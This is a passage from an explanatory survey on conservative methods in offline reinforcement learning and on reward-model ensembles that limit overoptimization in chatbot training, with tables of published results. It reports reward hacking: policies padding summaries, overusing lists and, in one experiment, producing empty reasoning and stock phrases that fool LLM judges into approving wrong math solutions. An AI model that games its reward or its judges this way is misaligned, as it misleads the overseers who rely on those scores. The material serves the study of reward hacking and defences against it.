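where u(s, a) measures the models' uncertainty. The original version uses the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts, so it also penalizes some outcome variance. Others use the disagreement between the models' average predictions.

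MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. If any two models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the simulated episode ends immediately with a large negative reward. In the delivery example, a jump would end the simulation if the models disagreed too much about where the robot would land.

CQL, by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, does not model the environment or measure uncertainty. While it learns Q from the data, it also tries to make this quantity small:

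α × [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ].

The first term is close to the highest value in the state, so training pushes high values down, while the second term pushes the recorded action's value up. At the ledge, where turning back is valued at 2 and jumping at 9, more than 99.9% of the downward push applies to the jump. A good action missing from the data would also lose value.

EDAC, by An, Moon and colleagues, trains N value functions and uses the lowest one in the Bellman update:

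r(s, a) + γ × min( Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′) ).

The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, so the minimum works like a lower confidence bound. It doesn't help when all the functions make the same error. EDAC therefore adds a training term that discourages the functions from responding in the same way to small changes in the action, which makes them disagree more about actions unlike the recorded ones.

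Researchers usually compare these methods on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behavior from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) collects results for twelve datasets in which a robot has to move forward quickly. The robot is the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker or the half-cheetah, which has one front leg and one back leg. The random datasets record random movements, and the medium-expert datasets mix behavior from a mediocre policy and an expert one. The comparison does not include MOReL.

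| Method | Year | Average, all 12 datasets | Random data | Medium-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2020 | 61.6 | 14.0 | 100.3 |
| MOPO | 2020 | 70.3 | 25.9 | 95.1 |
| EDAC | 2021 | 76.0 | 23.4 | 110.6 |
| MOBILE | 2023 | 80.0 | 29.7 | 112.0 |
| VIPO | 2025 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 113.6 |
| NEUBAY (no penalty) | 2025 | 80.1 | 31.9 | 115.0 |

The original four methods are no longer the best, but the leading method, VIPO, is also pessimistic, penalizing inconsistency in its value estimates. Ni and colleagues' NEUBAY performs almost as well without a penalty. The newer methods reach expert level when the data include expert behavior, but none comes near it when the data come from random behavior.

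These scores probably overstate how well the methods would do in practice. Researchers commonly choose the penalty weight and other settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the real test environment and keeping the best. Buckman and colleagues objected in 2020 that such tuning breaks the rules of the problem, and a hospital that can't experiment on patients couldn't do it. The scores also mostly measure a robot's speed and balance, and the only harm they reflect is falling.

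### Good behavior from the wrong rewards

Pessimism can affect behavior more than the rewards do. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They used several algorithms, including CQL and ATAC. ATAC judges a policy by an unfavorable value function that still fits the data. The table shows the agents' true scores on two hopper datasets. The medium data come from one mediocre policy, and the medium-replay data come from many policies of varying skill.

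| Rewards used in training | ATAC, medium | CQL, medium | ATAC, medium-replay | CQL, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.8 | 85.0 | 101.5 | 79.7 |
| All zero | 94.0 | 55.0 | 65.7 | 1.9 |
| Random | 92.3 | 36.9 | 77.2 | 7.6 |
| Reversed | 91.5 | 89.0 | 48.1 | 5.8 |

On the medium data, the recorded behavior scored 44.3 and imitation scored 53.3. The reversed rewards favored moving backward or falling, yet ATAC trained on them scored 91.5 and stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the policy that produced the data.

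Li and colleagues explain this by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the rewards it receives, right or wrong, without ever leaving the situations covered by the data. They call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct, which has nothing to do with an AI resisting shutdown. In the hopper data, recording stopped when the robot fell, and the researchers removed the falls before training with wrong rewards. The only way to stay within the remaining data for long is to keep hopping, and the recorded hopping mostly went forward.

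So the data have to favor good behavior. Li and colleagues call data positively biased if every policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong rewards also does well on the true ones. This can happen if people stop bad attempts early, so that long recordings are mostly good, or if an expert produced all the data. Half-cheetah recordings all have the same length, and in most cases agents trained on them with wrong rewards did no better than imitation. Positive bias is less likely when the data are diverse, so more varied data can make an agent more dependent on accurate rewards. The medium-replay data, for example, contain many ways to stay upright, some of them slow, and wrong rewards lowered the scores.

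A second theorem shows that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them indefinitely, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably stay safe whatever rewards it learns from. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets in which simulated robots and cars incur costs for unsafe behavior. They deleted every recorded step that had a cost and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, while the best specialized safety algorithm for each task did so on 7. However, the limit allowed a total cost of about 34 per episode, and on one driving task ATAC's total was almost six times the limit.

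The method also requires someone to have labeled the unsafe steps. If nobody marked a harm in the logs, the filter leaves it in and a pessimistic learner treats it as familiar. The survival instinct can also make bad behavior in the data harder to correct. Li and colleagues warn that it can preserve social biases even after the same data is relabeled with better rewards.

The results also make benchmark scores harder to interpret. An algorithm that is bad at maximizing reward may still do well on a hopper dataset because the data mostly allow good behavior. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on wrong rewards as a control.

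### What fixed caution costs

As in a single choice, a pessimistic agent misses good actions that the data rarely or never include. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines and a dataset of 100 plays, all on the first machine, which pays half the time. The second machine might be better or worse. Predictions from an ensemble trained on these data differed roughly ten times as much for the second machine as for the first, so an agent with a large enough penalty plays the first machine every time.

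An agent with a memory could try the second machine ten times and then stay with whichever looked better. If the second machine paid 90% of the time, this agent would win about 90 times, compared with 50 for the cautious one. If it paid only 10% of the time, the agent would still win about 46 times. Exploring is low-risk here because a losing play does little harm. If one play could wreck the robot, ten trials would be too dangerous.

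The cautious agent is limited because it learns its policy before deployment and ignores what happens afterward. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) that limited data leave an agent in the same position as one that can't see part of its surroundings. Suppose the data don't show which of two doors is unlocked. A policy that looks only at the current state may push the same locked door forever, while an adaptive policy tries the other door if the first doesn't open. The best policy therefore depends on what the agent has seen since deployment.

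Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions and adapts as new experience makes some of them more plausible than others. Ni and colleagues list its scores on eleven D4RL datasets, where APE-V averaged 72.7 and EDAC averaged 73.6. Adaptation did not produce a clear gain there, though Ghosh and colleagues describe the method as a first attempt and see promise in combining adaptation with pessimism.

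### Learning without a penalty

NEUBAY takes the adaptive approach further. Ni and colleagues train 100 models of the environment on the data and treat each as a possible version of the real world. The algorithm picks one model at random for each simulated episode and uses it throughout. The agent has a memory, so it can learn to recognize which version it is in and act accordingly. It maximizes its average reward over all the models, with no penalty for uncertainty.

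Removing the penalty brings back the danger of overestimated values, which NEUBAY reduces by simulating much further ahead than usual. A simulation of H steps gives the estimate

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q(s_H, a_H).

The last term is the one most likely to be too high. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256, so in long simulations most of the estimate comes from simulated rewards. Those rewards are reliable only while the model is accurate, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a simulation instead of lowering an action's value. Simulations often ran for 64 to 512 steps. Lowering the threshold to a level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded data exceed made them stop much sooner. Values then became far too high, and the average D4RL score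 fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether adding a penalty to NEUBAY would help. Besides D4RL, the table covers NeoRL, which has the same robots but less varied data, and four AntMaze tasks, in which a robot must find its way through a maze.

| Penalty weight λ | D4RL | NeoRL | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
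| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

Large penalties hurt performance everywhere, while small ones made little difference on D4RL. The comparison is somewhat biased against penalties, because the researchers had tuned NEUBAY's other settings without one. The averages also hide some large gains, such as on the medium hopper data, where a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

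Adaptation explains only part of NEUBAY's success. Without its memory, the agent's average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory was essential only in the mazes, where scores fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without it.

NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It did best with poor or fairly varied data. On the 15 datasets with decent but narrow data, it was among the best methods on only 3, and the best pessimistic methods had higher averages on every benchmark. NEUBAY trailed them widely in the mazes (28.8 against 64.9 over all six tasks) and on NeoRL (64.7 against 73.3), which suggests that pessimism is still the better choice when the data cover only a few ways of doing a task.

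NEUBAY was also less consistent. On the medium walker data it averaged 106.4 to VIPO's 93.1, but its standard deviation across six training runs was 23.0, while VIPO's was 1.8. An operator who can train only once and can't test the result before using it might reasonably prefer VIPO. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings where the agent can safely learn after deployment, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

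## Disagreement among reward models as a penalty

EDAC takes the lowest of several value estimates. Similarly, a chatbot developer can score each answer with an ensemble of reward models and penalize answers on which the models disagree. If one model scores an answer high and four others score it low, the high score probably comes from a flaw in that model.

### Combining the scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores r₁, …, r_k. Let m be their mean and s their standard deviation, so that s² is the average squared distance from m. Developers mostly use one of five rules to combine the scores:

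- the mean, m
- the median, which is the middle score
- the minimum, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus the standard deviation, m − s
- the mean minus λ times the variance, m − λs²

The last three lower an answer's score when the models disagree. Subtracting s gives a kind of lower confidence bound, with disagreement in place of the standard error. Subtracting the variance instead penalizes small disagreements less and large ones more. With λ = 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the score by 0.02 points, and a standard deviation of 2 lowers it by 2 points.

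The table applies the rules to three answers. Answer A is good, with a true reward of 2. B is off topic and C is padded, and both have a true reward of 0.5. The fifth model badly overrates B, and all five models overrate C.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Median | Minimum | m − s | m − 0.5s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
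| B (off topic) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| C (padded) | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Only the fifth model scores B above A, and A wins under every rule. The mean is the least robust rule, because a faulty score of 9 instead of 6 would raise B's mean to 2.2, above A's. The other four rules would still select A.

None of the rules rejects C. Its five scores are closer together than A's, so it even gets the smallest penalty of the three.

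The rules also need scores on a common scale, which ordinary training does not provide. Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt changes none of a model's preferences. Two models can therefore seem to disagree only because they have different zero points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, warns that developers often overlook this step.

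### Errors that disagreement can't detect

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics behind answer C. Suppose each model's error on an answer is c + uᵢ, where c is an error that all the models share and uᵢ is the model's own, independent of the rest. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k,

expected disagreement s² = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k.

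Averaging more reward models reduces the part of the mean's error that comes from each model's own errors, but not the part they all share. Disagreement depends only on the models' own errors, so the models can disagree widely while their mean is accurate, or agree closely while it is far off.

No formula that uses only the reward models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. If an answer were one point worse than we thought and every model overrated it by one more point, the scores would be the same. Detecting a shared error requires outside information, such as a verified answer, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

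If the models' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. When Afrin and Shihab measured this for publicly available reward models, four of them were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the researchers used another reward model as the truth, and its mistakes look exactly like errors that the other models share.

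Disagreement can also be a poor predictor of the errors of the ensemble as a whole. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement could identify the pairs of summaries most worth showing to human raters. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained the copies on human comparisons. Labeling the pairs on which the copies disagreed most produced no better reward models than labeling random pairs.

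To find out why, Gleave and Irving used a reward model trained on all the human data to supply the labels, so they could measure each error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 models and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error even in the larger ensemble. They suspected that the models were too similar because all came from one pretrained model. They studied only summaries and did not test a penalty, but a penalty relies on the same measure of disagreement.

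### Large gains in a simulated setting

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a much more hopeful conclusion. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and they trained five smaller reward models on its labels for answers to 46,000 prompts. The five differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

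In the main best-of-N experiments, each reward model had 44 million parameters and chose among up to 12,500 answers. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved on a single reward model. The gain in true reward was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 70%. With noisy labels, true reward eventually fell when answers were chosen by the mean, but not when they were chosen by the other two rules.

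The penalty itself contributed less than these figures suggest. With noisy labels, answers chosen by the five models' mean score beat those chosen by a single model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. By that measure, nearly all the benefit came from using five models instead of one.

Penalties mattered more under PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for chatbots. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained on the mean reward won 56.2% of comparisons with policies trained on single models, and the policy trained with the variance penalty won 63.1%. With 44-million-parameter reward models, disagreement among the models grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty evidently kept the policy away from answers that only some of the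 models scored highly.

Under PPO, the disagreement penalties did not prevent overoptimization by themselves, but they did when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence from the original policy. This KL penalty had a weight of 0.01 and caused no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a KL weight of 0.2, which reduced the true reward.

Coste and colleagues found that a fourth reward model helped noticeably and a fifth added little. They also found that ordinary validation can't identify which reward models are safe to optimize against. In one set of five, optimizing against the model with the worst validation loss did not cause overoptimization, while optimizing against others with better losses did.

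### How different the models need to be

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of reward models is more useful when its members have less in common. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This let them compare pretrain ensembles, whose five members come from different pretraining runs, with fine-tune ensembles, whose members share a pretraining run and differ only in fine-tuning.

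All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they differed much more in which outputs they scored highest. When two of the largest models each scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not.

The table shows how often the selected answer beat an unselected one from the same language model, according to a larger T5 reward model. Each summary was selected from 64 candidates and each assistant reply from 32. Answers selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on summaries and 77.9% on replies.

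| Rule | Summaries, fine-tune ensemble | Summaries, pretrain ensemble | Replies, fine-tune ensemble | Replies, pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

The plain mean did best in every column. On summaries, averaging five similar models gained 2.0 points over a single model, and using models from different pretraining runs gained another 2.7. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lost between 0.1 and 1.9 points, depending on the column. Subtracting it helped only in some of the tests on summaries with the two smaller sizes of reward model, and by at most one point, from 72.1% to 73.1%. So most of the benefit that people credit to penalizing disagreement comes from averaging, at least in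 best-of-N selection with reasonably good reward models.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and true reward sometimes fell. These drops were most common with single reward models and least common with pretrain ensembles, where they occurred only at the smallest size. However, the T5 judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it was judging, so it may have shared some of their errors. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, detected more overoptimization.

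The researchers also looked at how the answers themselves changed during reinforcement learning:

- The share of the assistant's replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons it was about 8% among preferred and rejected replies alike, so nothing in the data clearly favored lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original. Raters had only slightly favored longer summaries and copying.
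- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that leaves out the details has fewer chances to get one wrong.

Every model in the pretrain ensemble rewarded the changes to summaries, and several rewarded the lists. Averaging could not remove these errors, and the models disagreed too little for a penalty to correct them. None of these errors is dangerous, but an ensemble would also fail to detect a harmful behavior that all its models rewarded.

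### Why models agree far from their data

Reward models trained on the same comparisons have to give similar scores to answers like those in the data, but they may also agree too much on unusual answers, where the data doesn't constrain their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data.

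As a simplified example, suppose the training answers are 50 to 150 words long, and the longer ones are usually a little better. Five reward models each learn to add a fixed amount per word, between 0.009 and 0.011 points. Their scores run from 0.9 to 1.1 on a 100-word answer and from 9 to 11 on a rambling 1,000-word answer.

The models disagree more about the long answer, with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 0.07. But its mean score has risen by 9 points, so subtracting one standard deviation hardly matters. Even its lowest score, 9, is far above any of the short answer's scores. The penalty would have to exceed 14 standard deviations to reverse the choice, and a penalty that large would distort most other choices.

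The five models learned slightly different versions of the same mistake. Different random seeds vary the details, but they don't add any long, bad answers to the data. Different pretraining helps more because it gives the models different starting points, but they still learn from the same comparisons. If the raters preferred confident answers to correct ones, a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would too.

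### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Their measurements conflict less than these conclusions suggest, since both found that ensembles outperform single reward models and that overoptimization is harder to control with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N sampling.

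The verdicts differ partly because the labels came from different sources. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on labels from another reward model, the gold model, and added noise by flipping labels at random, which doesn't favor any particular kind of answer. Human raters make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, and these push all the models in the same direction. The gold model's scores also counted as the true reward, so if it overrated long answers, an answer that exploited this would have counted as an improvement.

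Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for more kinds of failure than the other study, which relied mainly on the gold score. They read the answers and measured their length, use of lists and copying. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at every setting of the KL penalty, which gives a policy more time to exploit flaws in the reward models. Their test is more relevant to a system that will act on people's behalf, because they trained their reward models on data from people.

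### Tests on newer models

More recent experiments mostly support the cautious verdict. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with PPO and used scores from a reward model based on Llama 3 as the true reward. The chatbot still overoptimized against ensembles of four reward models, both when it was trained on the lowest of the four scores and when the ensemble used a variance penalty.

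They then checked how well a single reward model could tell which of two answers was better. It was right 75.9% of the time when the answers contained only words that were plausible given its training data, but only 58.1% of the time, not much better than guessing, when they contained implausible words. Answers with implausible words became more common as training went on. Their method gives these words the lowest possible value, and it avoided overoptimization in their tests.

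Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used models with less in common. They trained a small Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it when four language models judged its solutions correct. The judges came from different families: Llama 3.2, SmolLM3, Mistral-Nemo and the Qwen3 model itself. The reward was the average log probability they assigned to the answer "Yes", which is somewhat more conservative than averaging the probabilities. If three judges give 99% and one gives 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, while averaging the logarithms corresponds to 31%.

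Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, as it had when the Qwen3 model was the only judge. The policy had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted. With one judge, these patterns included stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The experiment with several judges did not penalize disagreement, but a penalty could not have helped much against solutions that most of the judges endorsed.

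Afrin and Shihab compared the rules on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 candidate solutions to each. Choosing by the mean score of five reward models found a correct solution to 10.0% of the problems. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each reached 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The best single model reached 7.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%, so even the best rules missed most of the problems that had a correct candidate. The language model that wrote the solutions was tiny and got only 3% of them right, so the test could not have detected a modest advantage for any rule.

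### Cheaper ensembles

Separate reward models take up a lot of memory, so developers have tried sharing most of the model between them. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one language model with three small output layers, called heads, and took the lowest of the three scores. Under PPO, this did about as well as three full reward models and clearly better than one. It also needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

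Another option is to give each ensemble member its own low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies a large model without retraining it. *RewardUQ* compared four methods: adapters, several heads, dropout (randomly switching off parts of a single model), and a Bayesian output layer, which estimates uncertainty from a single head. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when it was already trained to judge answers. *RewardUQ* measured the reward models' accuracy and how well their uncertainty estimates reflected their chance of being wrong, but it did not optimize a policy against these models.

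Averaging the weights of several reward models merges them into one, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than with a single model. WARM, a 2024 method, does this with reward models that share a starting point. The merged model keeps some of the benefit of averaging separate scores, but it produces only one score per answer, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies some of a model's internal layers eight times, trains the copies to specialize, and then merges them. With 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, its better versions generally reached higher true reward under PPO than WARM or ensembles of four, but true reward still declined after its peak. The single reward model used as a baseline was weak, agreeing with people on only 44.6% of one set of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

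Merging reward models does not remove the errors they share either. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM in a setting where the higher-quality answers also carried an unwanted bias. The bias became more common under PPO, and as N grew in best-of-N, because the reward model scored the biased answers higher.

The extra computation a full ensemble needs depends on the size of the reward models relative to the language model that writes the answers. Processing a word takes roughly the same arithmetic per parameter whether a model is writing or scoring. Coste and colleagues' five small reward models had 220 million parameters in total and their language model had 1.4 billion, so scoring added about 16% to the arithmetic. If each reward model were as large as the language model, using five instead of one would triple the total arithmetic for writing and scoring.

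Selecting among many candidates takes a lot of computation in any case. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center chip, to write and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or about 42 minutes per prompt. Pretrain ensembles also require several pretraining runs, which take too much computation to be practical for a large language model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others could study such ensembles without repeating the pretraining.

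### Checking against outside information

Since the scores can't reveal an error that all the models share, a developer might do better to spend part of the budget on verified answers. Afrin and Shihab showed how such answers can guarantee a limit on an ensemble's error under best-of-N selection. With 80 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, the limit was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

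Verified answers can improve training even when there are too few of them to certify it. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their experiment with the Qwen3 model as the only judge, but showed it the correct answer to some of the problems before it gave its verdict. Accuracy stayed stable through the long training run when the judge saw correct answers for 10% of the problems, and fell only slightly when it saw them for 1%. Accuracy was therefore more stable with one judge and a few known answers than with four judges and none.

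## Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-N sampling

A developer with only one reward model can check how unusual an answer is instead of looking for disagreement between models. Reward models tend to make their worst errors on unusual answers, and best-of-N sampling finds those answers if N is large enough. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model gives that answer the highest score. The chance that this answer appears and wins is 0.1% with 10 candidates and 63% with 10,000.

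The system can lower the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar, but this works only if the bad answer looks strange. It can instead leave the scores alone and limit how far the selected answers, taken together, may drift from the reference policy. This works even if the bad answer looks ordinary, but it also holds back rare, excellent answers.

### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. Their measure of unfamiliarity comes from methods that encourage reinforcement learning agents to explore. In random network distillation, a 2018 method of this kind, a network with fixed random weights turns each situation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts well in familiar situations and badly in new ones, so the agent earns extra reward wherever the prediction error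 is large. Caution subtracts the error instead:

1. The developer takes the output of the reward model's first ten layers as the target. These numbers are the reward model's internal description of an answer.
2. The language model answers a set of training questions, and a small network learns to predict the target for those answers. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong.
3. For a new answer y, the unfamiliarity u(y) is the squared distance between the predicted and actual numbers.
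4. The system draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest r̂(y) − λu(y).

The term u(y) measures how unfamiliar an answer looks, not how wrong its score might be, so the true reward isn't guaranteed to exceed the adjusted score, even though the formula resembles a lower confidence bound. Yu and colleagues rescaled scores and unfamiliarity to the same average and spread, and in their tests λ is effectively the penalty's share of the total. At λ = 0 the system picks the answer with the highest reward model score, and at λ = 1 it picks the most familiar answer.

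The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the reward model was a small public one from the OpenAssistant project. The researchers trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on harder math problems from MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard to see how it did outside math. The table shows each rule's percentage of correct answers at its best N and at N = 512, the largest N they tried.

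| Selection rule | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

At N = 512, adding the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points. A developer who knew the best N could have gained 7.8 of those points by drawing fewer candidates instead. With each rule at its best N, caution scored 3.3 points higher. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% matches the result of comparing caution at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined rule's accuracy still fell 7.5 points between its best N and N = 512, so the penalty reduced overoptimization there but did not stop it.

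The choice of target affects accuracy. With random numbers as the target, as in the original exploration method, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%. A more accurate predictor can also make the penalty less effective. Larger networks cut the prediction error roughly in half, but final accuracy was 78 to 80%, compared with 81 to 82% for the small ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a network which predicts too well also predicts the features of strange answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

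Measuring how unfamiliar an answer is takes about as much computation as scoring it, so penalizing unfamiliar answers takes less computation than using an ensemble of five reward models.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified model, where each answer is a list of features that follow a bell curve. The reward model weighs the relevant features correctly but also rewards some irrelevant ones. If both kinds contribute equally to the variation in scores, best-of-N without caution achieves 71% of the best available gain in true reward for any N. With caution, the shortfall from the best available gain stays below a fixed limit. Because the available gain keeps growing as N grows, the share achieved approaches 100%.

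This theorem doesn't explain the results in the table, because in the simplified model best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. The theorem also assumes that the answers used to train the predictor contain none of the irrelevant features. In the experiments, the predictor learned from the language model's ordinary answers, which presumably contained some of them.

### Why familiarity alone beat the reward model

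On the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model. With a single candidate, every rule returns the same random answer, so a random answer on BIG-Bench Hard can't have been right much more than 17.3% of the time. The most familiar of 512 answers was right 22.1% of the time, so familiarity carried some information about correctness. This reward model's highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers.

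Some of that information was about formatting. The GSM8K instructions told the model to put its final number after four hash signs. The reward model ranked one long, wrong answer without the hash signs first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the hash signs from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues write that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but not all follow the format, and that the penalty at least filters out those that don't.

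If the grader counts a right number in the wrong format as a mistake, part of the gain comes from following instructions rather than from better reasoning. The experiments don't show how large that part is. Yu and colleagues' baselines don't include the obvious check of discarding every answer without the hash signs and letting the reward model choose among the rest. If that worked as well as caution, a line of code could replace the second network.

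Formatting may not be the full explanation. When a model solves most GSM8K problems, its typical solution is usually right, and wrong solutions can fail in many different ways, so a familiar-looking solution may also be more likely to be correct. This advantage would disappear on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If the model's usual answer was harmful, the penalty would favor that harmful answer.

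Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks, but they measured only whether answers were correct. Their reward model was also unusually easy to outperform on the harder tests, so the results give little evidence of how much the penalty would improve on a good one.

### Limiting the selection with chi-squared divergence

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the scores as they are but stop the system from relying on them too heavily. They call their method inference-time pessimism because it works while the model is answering a question, without any further training. If scores run from 0 to 1, the method has three steps:

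1. Draw N candidates from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, r̂(y) − c) over all the candidates equals a chosen number β.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with probability (r̂(y) − c)/(1 − c), or never if its score is below c. Return the first one accepted.

A candidate's chance of being returned is proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. The table shows the method's target chances for five equally common answers.

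| β | Cutoff | Score 1.0 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | 36% | 26% | 19% | 13% | 6% |

As β increases, the method goes from acting like best-of-N to acting almost like a random draw. No answer becomes more than about 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however many candidates there are. With β = 0.2 this factor is 6, so the bad answer that the chatbot gives once in 10,000 tries would appear at most about 6 times in 10,000, instead of 63% of the time.

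In mathematical terms, the method picks the policy π that maximizes

average estimated reward − β × chi-squared divergence from the reference policy.

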